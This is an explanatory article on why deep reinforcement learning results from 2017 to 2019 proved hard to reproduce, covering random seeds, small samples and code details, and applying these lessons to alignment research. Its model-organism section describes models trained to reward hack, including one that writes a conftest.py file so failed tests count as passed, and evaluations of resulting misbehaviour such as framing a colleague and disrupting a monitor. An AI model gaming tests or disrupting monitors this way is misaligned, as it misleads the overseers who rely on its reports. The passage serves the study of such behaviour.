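# The deep reinforcement learning reproducibility crisis as a precedent for alignment research

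## What do a training run, a seed and a model organism mean here?

The deep reinforcement learning reproducibility crisis was a period, roughly from 2017 to 2019, when researchers found that many published results in their field depended on things the papers had left out. These ranged from lucky random numbers to small tricks in the code and the choice of which results to print. Researchers could leave these out without committing fraud. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes in the direction of higher scores. In deep RL, the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

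Some researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, now also use RL. They train bad habits into language models so that they can study those habits under controlled conditions. Their training algorithms descend from the ones whose results were hard to reproduce in 2017. Readers need a few terms to assess the evidence on whether the newer experiments have the same problem.

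### One simulated robot, one training run

A common test case in the 2017 papers was the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The *Hopper* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of RL test environments, gives the robot's current specification. At every time step the agent, the program that controls the robot, receives 11 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speeds of all these parts. It returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the three hinges. The rule that turns the 11 numbers into the three is called the policy, and in deep RL it is a neural network.

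Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time and earns a reward:

reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot's torso sinks below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means the robot has fallen. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps. The usual score in deep RL is the return, which is the total reward over the episode.

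Very different behaviours can earn the same return. A Hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000, and so does one that moves forward at a speed of 1 and falls over halfway through. A return of 3,000 takes a full episode at an average speed of about 2. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that one algorithm's agents just kept the robot upright until time ran out, collecting the bonus for not falling. In another test, a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without properly swimming. This led them to ask researchers to show the learned behaviour as well as the score.

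At the start of training the weights are random, and the robot soon falls. Most of the algorithms in this story improve on that with a policy gradient, which OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text from 2018, describes as pushing up the probability of actions that lead to higher return and pushing down the rest. One round goes like this. The program runs the current policy and records a batch of experience, 4,000 steps in OpenAI's own benchmark. For each action it estimates the advantage: how much better that action was than the policy's average choice in the same situation. Then it moves the weights:

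new θ = old θ + α × average over episodes of Σ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A for the advantage. The sum runs over the steps of an episode. ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the action more likely, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of that change. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The program then collects a new batch with the updated policy and repeats the update. At 4,000 steps a batch, a 3-million-step benchmark takes 750 rounds.

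A run is one complete training of this kind, from the starting weights to the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The run's learning curve plots average return against the number of steps. In 2017, researchers mostly judged algorithms by comparing these curves.

In RL, unlike most other machine learning, a policy's behavior affects the data it learns from. A network learning to label photographs sees the same photographs whatever it predicts, but a Hopper's training data come from its own attempts. A policy that happens to lurch forward in the first few batches goes on to learn from different experience than one that happens to topple backward. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect. The effects of early luck can also last because policies tend to become less random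 as training goes on, which OpenAI warns can trap them in mediocre behavior.

### Seeds and hyperparameters

A program gets its random numbers from a generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. In a Hopper run, that sequence determines the starting weights and the order in which the program feeds recorded experience to the network. It also determines exploration, which is the random noise the program adds to the policy network's average torques so that the robot tries variations. Finally, it determines the environment's own randomness, a random change of up to 0.005 to each position and velocity at the start of every episode.

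A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. OpenAI's code for the basic policy gradient lists the seed (0 by default) alongside the learning rate (0.0003), but researchers should treat the two differently. The learning rate is part of the method. A researcher can give reasons for choosing it, and others can expect a good value to keep working. The seed is an arbitrary number, and changing it gives a new run of the same method, so any claim about the method should still hold when the seed changes.

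### The algorithms

Three algorithms dominate the older literature. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), from Schulman, Levine and colleagues in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), takes the largest step it can to improve the policy while limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from 2017, has the same aim but is simpler, and it performs at least as well as TRPO according to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), learns both to estimate the return from each action and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate.

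The related method for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The vocabulary carries over with little change. The language model is the policy, a written answer is the episode, and the reward might be 1 if the answer is a program that passes its tests and 0 if it fails. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how well the policy will do, as a baseline for the advantage. GRPO drops that network. It has the model write several answers to the same prompt and grades each against the group:

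advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two answers out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A trick can be reinforced only if it appears among the sampled answers, so chance can affect what the model learns. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard version of GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a term of strength β that keeps the model close to its starting version.

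### Three ways to reproduce a result

Researchers define "reproduce" in conflicting ways. Nagarajan and colleagues use "replicability" for repeating an experiment exactly and getting the same numbers, and "reproducibility" for repeating it with minor differences and reaching the same qualitative result. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook, took "reproducibility" to mean duplicating a prior study's results with the original investigator's materials in a conference talk, *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

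An exact repeat uses the same code, seed and machine, and should give the same run down to the last digit, which makes it good for auditing and finding bugs. A re-run keeps the code but changes the seed, to test whether the recipe works or the first run was lucky. In a rebuild, another team writes its own code from the published description, perhaps for a different model. A successful rebuild is the most impressive of the three, but a failed one is hard to interpret, because the original may have been lucky, the description may have left out something important, or the effect may not extend to the new setting. Golechha, Black and Bloom faced this problem in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), when they rebuilt an experiment by the AI company Anthropic without the company's models or the details of its training system.

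Fixing the seed can at most make a training run repeat exactly, and often it doesn't do even that. Nagarajan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Breakout with every source of randomness controlled, and five runs were identical, each scoring 146.7. They then changed only the graphics processor's arithmetic, returning it to the default, which introduces tiny numerical differences between runs. The final scores of five such runs had a standard deviation of about 12 percent of their average. The fully controlled program also produced different learning curves on two different machines, so a seed printed in a paper is of limited use to a reader with other hardware.

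Even a perfect exact repeat still repeats the luck of the original run. If seed 3 produced an unusually good Hopper agent, running seed 3 again will produce the same agent, and it won't show how seeds 4 to 10 would have done. Nagarajan and colleagues accept this, but they value exact repeats because a false finding can be repeated exactly too, which lets other people work out how it arose.

### Model organisms, reward hacking and emergent misalignment

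Biologists study flies and mice in the hope that the findings carry over to other species. In alignment research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a worrying trait so that they can study it. An example is a language model trained on programming exercises with faulty tests so that researchers can see what else it learns besides cheating. Golechha and colleagues point out that the analogy is limited because the models that alignment researchers ultimately worry about do not exist yet, so nobody can compare a model organism with them. They therefore favour organisms whose training resembles what could plausibly happen at a real developer.

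Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In the programming exercises, a model can make failed tests count as passed by writing a file called conftest.py, which a common testing tool loads automatically.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on something narrow. The main example here is the 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to code. Golechha and colleagues' version of those evaluations includes Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption.

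### Existence claims and comparative claims

How many runs an experiment needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. An existence claim is a claim that a behaviour can arise at all, for instance that RL on hackable coding tasks can produce a model that frames a colleague. One run can support it, provided the original model did not already behave that way and the grading is right. Golechha and colleagues had to correct the grading they started from, because it could count gibberish or a misread question as misalignment.

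A comparative claim is that one condition produces more of something than another, for example that models which learned to cheat frame colleagues more often than models that went through the same training with the cheats disabled. Testing it takes several runs per condition, because the difference between two single runs reflects both the effect and chance. If results from runs of the same recipe have standard deviation s, the difference between the averages of n runs per condition has a standard error of s × √(2/n). When s is 5 percentage points, that standard error is about 7 points with one run per condition and about 3 with five. With only one run per condition, researchers also can't estimate s. Asking a model more test questions makes the measurement of that model more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs.

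It is harder to show that a training recipe never produces a dangerous habit than to show that it can. If a recipe produces the habit in one run out of ten, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five runs will show it.

Nearly all the disputed results of 2017 were comparative, since a typical deep RL paper introduced a new algorithm and reported that it beat the old ones. Work on model organisms mixes comparative claims with existence claims. Golechha and colleagues published transcripts of strikingly bad behaviour, and said that they had picked them by hand and did not see high misalignment consistently across runs. Hand-picked transcripts can still show that the behaviour exists, but a comparison based on them would be invalid.

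### A short timeline

- August 2017: Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, report that two groups of runs with identical settings and different seeds can give clearly different learning curves.
- September 2017: Henderson and colleagues, an overlapping team, widen the study to four algorithms and to differences between codebases.
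- 5 December 2018: Pineau brings the problem to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and proposes a reproducibility checklist.
- March 2026: Golechha and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, publish what is to their knowledge the first rebuild of Anthropic's experiment with open models and tools.

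## Why did the same deep RL algorithm give different results on different seeds?

In 2017 Islam and colleagues pointed out that several public RL codebases included a tool for finding the best random seed, which would be useful only if the seed affected results. They asked whether a researcher could make a standard algorithm look significantly worse, or a new one significantly better, by changing only the seed.

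They trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six torques to control instead of the Hopper's three, using identical code and hyperparameters but different seeds. They then randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on them gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson and colleagues published the same comparison a month later, with statistics that match to the fourth decimal place. Nagarajan and colleagues called it perhaps the most shocking result in Henderson's paper.

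A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups came from the same source. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. Here the groups did come from the same source, so a p-value of 0.0016 meant either a rare accident or a faulty test.

### Problems with the first test

A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter within each group, and assumes the observations are independent. Islam and colleagues ran their t-test across all of training instead of on one score per run. Points on the same learning curve are not independent, so ten runs give only ten independent observations, however many points their curves have. A run that leads after 1,000 rounds will usually still lead after 1,010, because its network's weights have changed only slightly.

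It is also unclear what the team calculated. If they pooled all the points, they counted each run many times and the p-value is far too small. But they seem to have done something else, because with five runs on each side, a t of −9.09 would normally go with a p of about 0.00002, roughly a hundredth of the published figure. Perhaps they ran a test at every point of the curves and averaged the t-values and the p-values separately, which would fit their description of an "average 2-sample t-test". That is less harmful than pooling, but the resulting number is hard to interpret, and there are still only five runs on each side, however long the curves are.

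The other weakness is that Islam and colleagues reported a single split. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a sound test at the 0.05 level would flag about six of them by chance. Even if the ten scores were normally distributed, comparing the best five with the worst five would typically give a t of about 4.2 and a p of about 0.003. They grouped their runs at random, so they didn't pick the most extreme split on purpose, but one split doesn't show how the other 125 would have looked. They ran the same test on Hopper, where the two groups did not differ significantly (t = 2.22, p = 0.18), and reported that result in a footnote.

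The five-against-five split therefore supports the claim that one algorithm can produce two average curves that look like they came from different algorithms, even when each curve averages five runs, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### The same code tested against itself

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, answered it with a better test. They opened with learning curves for what they called two famous deep RL algorithms on HalfCheetah, five runs of each, with confidence bands that barely overlapped. They reduced each run to one number, its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes, which removes the problem of dependent points. Then they applied Welch's t-test, a version that allows the two groups to have different spreads:

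t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and N is the number of runs in each. The result was p = 0.031. Colas and colleagues also tried a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and records how much the gap between the averages varies. The 95 percent interval for the gap ran from 259 to 1,564 points of return. The difference was significant under both tests. They then revealed that both groups were runs of the same algorithm, the DDPG code from OpenAI's Baselines library.

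This is again only one example, and a tutorial's example may be picked to make a point, so the tutorial also reports how often such false positives occur. Its test repeatedly drew two random groups of N runs from a pool of 42 DDPG runs and checked for a significant difference. Because all the runs used the same setup, every significant result was a false positive. A threshold of 0.05 is supposed to hold false positives to 5 percent, but with five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave about 10 percent and Welch's test slightly more than 5. The bootstrap does worse because it treats the sample as representative of all possible runs, and five runs are too few for that. Welch's test compensates for small groups by requiring a larger t.

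These rates are much less alarming than the 2017 figure. A researcher who scored each run once and used Welch's test would get false positives only slightly more often than the test's nominal rate. But Henderson and colleagues complained in 2017 that few RL papers tested for significance. Most of the papers they surveyed averaged three to five runs, and some averaged only their best runs. A typical paper also compared algorithms on several tasks, which raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons, a 5 percent false-positive rate gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, and a 10 percent rate gives a 65 percent chance.

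### What five runs can miss

Small samples also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah in a pilot with five runs of each. The version that explores by adding noise to its actions averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the version that adds noise to the network's weights averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990. The gap of 1,382 points is nearly 40 percent of the weaker version's score, yet Welch's test gave p = 0.1.

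With five runs per group, the standard error of the gap is √(1341²/5 + 990²/5), or about 745, so t = 1382/745 ≈ 1.85. With that many runs and these spreads, t has to exceed about 1.88 to be significant in a one-sided test. If the true gap is exactly 1,382, repeated experiments would give t-values centred close to 1.85, and slightly more than half would fall below the threshold. Colas and colleagues put the chance of missing the difference at 51 percent. With ten runs per group, the standard error falls to about 527, so the same gap gives t = 2.62, and the threshold falls to about 1.74. The chance of missing the difference drops to 19 percent.

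Even these figures are generous, because they come from a one-sided test, which assumes that the researcher knows in advance which algorithm should win. A two-sided test raises the threshold for five runs to about 2.34, and it would miss this gap roughly two-thirds of the time with five runs and 30% of the time with ten.

When the team ran each version ten times, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037. The standard deviations changed to 1,086 and 1,454, so the version that had varied less in the pilot now varied more. Colas and colleagues calculated that a researcher who uses a five-run pilot to decide how many runs to do could get an unluckily low estimate of the spread and plan for seven runs when they need seventeen.

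The example was not unusually hard. In a follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) trained two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. The average scores differed by 0.93 standard deviations, a gap that takes 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect reliably. In their simulations with bell-shaped scores, five runs per algorithm detected a true gap of one standard deviation only 27 percent of the time.

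### How a small difference grows

These samples are too small because results vary so much between runs, and much of that variation comes from the way RL gathers data. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment shows this clearly on the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The algorithm stores its last million steps of experience and trains on random batches drawn from them.

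Take two agents that have the same starting weights and receive the same random numbers, and differ only in how the graphics processor rounds its arithmetic:

1. The rounding makes their weights differ far behind the decimal point. For tens of thousands of steps they still choose the same actions.
2. At some moment two actions have almost equal predictions, and the tiny difference decides between them. One paddle goes left and the other goes right.
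3. The balls now follow different paths, so the agents see different screens and put different experience into their stores.
4. Training on different experience moves the weights further apart, and the agents disagree about more and more actions.

The learning curves of Nagarajan and colleagues fit this cascading effect, since the runs stayed close together early in training and spread out later.

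Luck in exploration compounds in a similar way. A Hopper agent that first learns to stand still collects the bonus for staying upright, and the update makes standing still more likely. The agent then lurches forward less often, so it has fewer chances to find out that running earns more reward.

Nagarajan and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time and held the rest fixed, with five runs for each source. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. "Best" refers to each run's highest-scoring checkpoint, which many papers reported instead of the final one.

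| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Spread of final scores | Spread of best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Graphics processor rounding | 126.5 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| Choice of training batches | 132.8 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 29.0 | 37.7% | 26.0% |

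Each source of variation was enough by itself to make the runs differ. The ranking of the sources is less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from five values is very rough. For bell-shaped data, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Batch choice has the smallest effect on the final scores but one of the largest on the best scores, mainly because one agent briefly scored over 200. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish statistically that starting weights matter more than exploration. The last row also comes from a harder version of the game, in which the program repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

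If self-generated data amplifies the differences between seeds, runs that learn from a fixed dataset should agree more closely. Two papers from 2026 suggest that they do. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) covers offline RL, in which agents learn only from recorded behaviour, on tasks where they have to reach a given goal. The variance between seeds averaged between 0.001 and 0.006, so success rates typically differed by 3 to 8 percentage points. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) covers agents that learn to reach goals in a small 8×8 environment from their own attempts. Their success rates ranged from about 26 to 67 percent across seeds, although their training statistics looked alike. The agent with the highest success rate during training came sixth in the evaluation. The two papers also use different tasks and algorithms, so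 the contrast is only suggestive, and the whole gap can't be attributed to fixed data.

### Runs that learn and runs that never start

Amplification often produces two groups of scores instead of a continuous spread. Colas and colleagues noticed that their 42 DDPG scores seemed to form two clusters. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger saw the pattern more clearly in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021). They trained a leading algorithm of the time 40 times on each of five simulated robot tasks. On the walker task, most runs learned well and reached similar scores, but several had made no progress halfway through training, and most of those never did.

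An average of five runs is unreliable when results split like this. Suppose an algorithm's runs reach a return of 4,000 half the time and stall at 1,000 otherwise. Each successful run adds 600 points to a group's average, so the average depends mostly on how many of the five runs succeed. Two groups of five runs of this same algorithm will differ by at least 1,200 points about 34 percent of the time, and by at least 1,800 points about 11 percent of the time. When one outcome is rare, a group of five may miss it entirely. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm with an average return of about −425, although most of its agents get about −450 and a few get −250. Those figures would fit one lucky run in eight, and at that rate a group of five would contain no lucky run about half the time.

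Split results are common. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) maps the returns of three algorithms across many settings of the learning rate and the weight given to future rewards. By the last phase of training, the distribution of returns had more than one peak at 49 percent of the settings for DQN (the standard form of deep Q-learning), 61 percent for SAC and 80 percent for PPO. Many of those settings were too poor for anyone to choose for a paper, but the settings with a single peak were generally not the ones with the best returns, so a researcher could not avoid the problem by tuning for performance.

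Results in newer work also depend on the seed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some agents trained on 10,000 equations got stuck while others learned to solve most of them, though the runs differed only in their seeds. The most effective remedy was a training schedule that steers the agent towards equations on which it is making progress. With this schedule, six of eight runs did not get stuck, and those six solved an average of 83 percent of the test equations.

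Bjorck and colleagues tested whether some seeds are simply good and others bad. On each task, they ran ten pairs of runs, starting both runs in a pair from the same weights and initial experience but letting all later randomness differ. If some starting points were lucky, the two runs in a pair should have tended to succeed or fail together, but their scores were almost uncorrelated. This seems to conflict with Nagarajan and colleagues' table, in which starting weights caused the largest spread of final scores in the standard game. Both results can hold if training amplifies any disturbance. Different starting weights would then produce different outcomes, but so would later randomness, so the starting weights would do little to predict which runs succeed. The experiments also used different algorithms and tasks, so this does not prove that the results agree.

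Bjorck and colleagues then traced many of the failed runs to the function that squeezes the network's raw output into torques between −1 and 1. When the raw output is very large, the torque sits at the end of the range and hardly changes with the weights, so the training signal nearly vanishes. All the walker runs seemed to begin in this state, and most escaped it. Three changes to the training, including one that keeps the network's internal values at a fixed size, cut the standard deviation on the walker task from 350 to 6 and raised the average return from 769 to 964. Across 21 tasks, a fuller set of fixes reduced the average standard deviation more than threefold. Much of the remaining variation was on tasks with rare rewards, where an agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn anything.

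So part of the variation between seeds that people in 2017 attributed to RL itself came from a fixable defect in particular programs. Runs diverge because each agent generates its own training data, but how far they diverge depends on whether a run that starts badly can recover. Bjorck and colleagues studied one family of agents and expected other algorithms to need other fixes.

### Variation after training

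Some apparent differences between seeds come from evaluation rather than training. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every finished agent play 100 games. In one case, all ten agents had about the same wide range of scores, so a researcher who scored each agent on only a few games would have seen differences between seeds where there were none.

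On Space Invaders, by contrast, the scores formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten agents, which suggests real differences between runs. On Q*bert, individual agents trained with A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, produced two clusters of scores. Their overall average of 2,425 was one of the scores they achieved least often. The other two algorithms did not produce this pattern on Q*bert, so the game itself is probably not the cause. PPO averaged 209.3 on Breakout with a standard error of only 3.2, even though its scores in single games covered almost the whole range available on the first level.

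This kind of noise is easy to remove, because playing more games takes far less computation than training more agents. It also can't explain the main results. Colas and colleagues averaged 100 episodes per run, and Bjorck and colleagues confirmed that the noise from their evaluation episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.

### How strong is the finding?

The p-value of 0.0016 deserves no weight, but there is other evidence that seeds matter. Colas and colleagues calculated their false-positive and miss rates from one score per run, and Bjorck and colleagues' failed runs are visible in the individual learning curves without any test. These results show that five runs per algorithm cannot settle a difference of about one standard deviation, and that even a larger difference is unreliable when runs fall into two clusters or when a paper makes many comparisons. This conclusion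 is narrower than the famous figure suggests, and it doesn't mean that most five-run comparisons in the literature were wrong.

Besides the disputed split, Henderson and colleagues compared the final returns of four algorithms (DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR, a relative of TRPO), with five runs of each. They used an ordinary t-test, which doesn't have the problem of dependent points here. On HalfCheetah, three of the six pairs differed at the 0.05 level. A standard correction for making six comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and only the difference between DDPG, with an average return of 5,037, and TRPO, with 1,255, meets it (p = 0.002). On Hopper, two pairs differed at the 0.05 level, but neither difference is significant after the correction.

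## How much of a reported improvement came from details in the code?

DDPG's lead over TRPO on HalfCheetah is the difference between two averages, both from OpenAI's Baselines library. Henderson and colleagues also ran other public implementations of the two algorithms. Some implementations of the same algorithm differed in performance as much as different algorithms do.

In Henderson and colleagues' most striking comparison, TRPO on HalfCheetah averaged 3,576 in the rllab library and 1,046 in Baselines after 500 rounds of training. They describe the hyperparameters as the same, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of the code. Islam and colleagues had already published the same rllab figure, to the second decimal place, as the average of five runs with the best settings they had found. The episode counts in that earlier paper imply about 25,000 steps per round, while Henderson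 and colleagues' default for TRPO was 5,000, so the rllab agents may have had five times as much experience.

In a fairer comparison from the same paper, every version runs for 2 million steps and has a policy network with two layers of 64 units. The table shows the average return of five runs, plus or minus the standard error.

| Algorithm | Code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
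| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

The original TRPO code beat the Baselines version on HalfCheetah by about six standard errors, too large a gap for random seeds to explain. The Baselines version did slightly better on Hopper, so neither program was simply broken. Researchers whose new algorithm got a return of 1,500 on HalfCheetah could have reported a large win over TRPO or a clear loss to it, depending on which code they downloaded.

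Even here, the implementations differed in more than code. The rllab version of TRPO predicted returns with a linear function, while the others used a neural network. Baselines TRPO also averaged only 205, far below its 1,255 in the four-algorithm comparison, so some other setting probably changed as well. The DDPG comparison isolates the effect of the code better, because Henderson and colleagues kept all the hyperparameters at their defaults, and Baselines still averaged 2.7 times as much as rllab on HalfCheetah.

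### Nine changes to PPO

These comparisons show that code matters, but not which parts of it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through OpenAI's PPO code and found nine changes to the algorithm that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The TRPO code that served as PPO's baseline lacked them. They called these changes code-level optimizations:

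1. Value clipping limits how far an update can move the program's predictions of return.
2. Reward scaling divides rewards by a running measure of their spread.
3. Orthogonal initialization draws the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate during training.
5. Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
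6. Observation normalization rescales the agent's inputs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts off inputs outside a range, usually −10 to 10.
8. Hyperbolic tangent activations set the function that the networks apply between layers.
9. Global gradient clipping shrinks any update whose overall gradient is longer than 0.5.

Value clipping concerns PPO's second network, which predicts the return from each situation. The PPO paper trains it to minimize the squared error between its prediction V and a target. The code uses a different loss:

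loss = max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²]

V_old is the prediction before the update, and the clip function limits V to within ε of it, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose V_old is 10 and the target is 12. Once V reaches 10.2, the second term stays at 1.8² = 3.24 and is the larger of the two, so moving V closer to 12 does not lower the loss any further until the next round.

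Reward scaling keeps a rolling sum of rewards, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, with γ = 0.99 in these experiments. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. If that standard deviation is 50, a reward of 2 reaches the algorithm as 0.04. Scaling also changes the effect of value clipping, because a limit of 0.2 is very tight when predicted returns are in the hundreds and loose when they are close to 1. Testing either change alone could therefore mislead researchers about its effect in the full program.

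Annealing reduces the learning rate α as training goes on. Shengyi Huang and four co-authors document the usual schedule in the ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a post for a leading machine learning conference. On simulated robots, the rate falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero:

α at step t = 0.0003 × (1 − t/T)

T is the planned length of the run. After one million steps, an agent in a three-million-step run still has a learning rate of 0.0002, while an agent in a one-million-step run has stopped learning. Two learning curves can therefore differ at the same step just because the researchers planned runs of different lengths.

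Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations of the first four optimizations, on a simulated walker and a simulated humanoid. They used five seeds per combination and picked the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and within the settings tested, PPO reached its highest returns only with all three. Testing all nine optimizations this way would have taken 512 combinations, and the team didn't have the computing power for that.

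### Separating the algorithm from the code

To keep each new policy close to the previous one, TRPO limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. PPO works with the ratio ρ, the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and maximizes the average of

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where A is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once it is 20 percent more likely than before. Researchers widely believed that this clipping made PPO better than TRPO.

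However, the usual comparison between PPO and TRPO changed both the update step and the optimizations. Engstrom and colleagues therefore built PPO-M, which has PPO's step without the optimizations, and TRPO+, which has TRPO's step with them. They tuned each program by grid search and trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table. The brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Program | Step | Optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
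|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | Yes | 3,292 [3,157, 3,426] | 2,513 [2,391, 2,632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | PPO | No | 2,735 [2,602, 2,866] | 2,142 [2,008, 2,279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | Yes | 3,050 [2,976, 3,126] | 2,466 [2,381, 2,549] | 1,030 [979, 1,083] |
| TRPO | TRPO | No | 2,791 [2,709, 2,873] | 2,043 [1,948, 2,136] | 586 [576, 596] |

They summarized these results with two measures. Average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is the largest effect of changing the step, and average code-level improvement (ACLI) is the largest effect of adding the optimizations:

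AAI = max(|PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO|)

ACLI = max(|PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO|)

On Hopper, switching between PPO's step and TRPO's changes the return by 47 points with the code-level optimizations and 99 without them. The average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is the larger of these differences, 99. Adding the optimizations raises PPO's return by 371 points and TRPO's by 423. The average code-level improvement (ACLI) is the larger of these gains, and the published figure of 421 is only trivially different. AAI is 242 and ACLI is 557 on Walker2d, and they are 224 and 444 on Humanoid, so by these measures the optimizations have a larger effect than the choice of step on all three tasks.

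Both measures are called averages but are maximums. The contrast is sharper with true averages. Switching from TRPO's step to PPO's changes the return by an average of +93 on Walker2d, +73 on Hopper and −68 on Humanoid, while adding the optimizations raises it by an average of 408, 397 and 288, respectively.

The table can also be used to estimate how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from the code. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points. The optimizations account for 371 of those points if they are added after the switch from TRPO's step to PPO's, and 423 if they are added before it, or 79 to 90 percent of the lead. On Walker2d, the same calculation gives 52 to 111 percent of a 501-point lead. The 111 percent figure means that PPO's step did slightly worse than TRPO's when neither had the optimizations. On Humanoid, the range is 60 to 202 percent, which is too wide to be very useful. Still,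 the optimizations account for more than half of the lead on every task in either order.

Engstrom and colleagues went further and wrote that the core algorithm did not seem to affect return significantly once they held the optimizations fixed. Their own Humanoid results contradict this: TRPO+ beat PPO by 224 points, and the intervals are far apart. Tuning may explain part of that gap, because they searched for the best combination of optimizations for TRPO+ and gave it an adjustable KL limit, while PPO used the combination from OpenAI's code.

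### PPO without clipping

The team also removed the clip from PPO and kept the optimizations. This version, PPO-NoClip, averaged 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO-M, which has the clip but not the optimizations, on all three tasks, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping isn't necessary for high performance and that PPO-NoClip often matches standard PPO.

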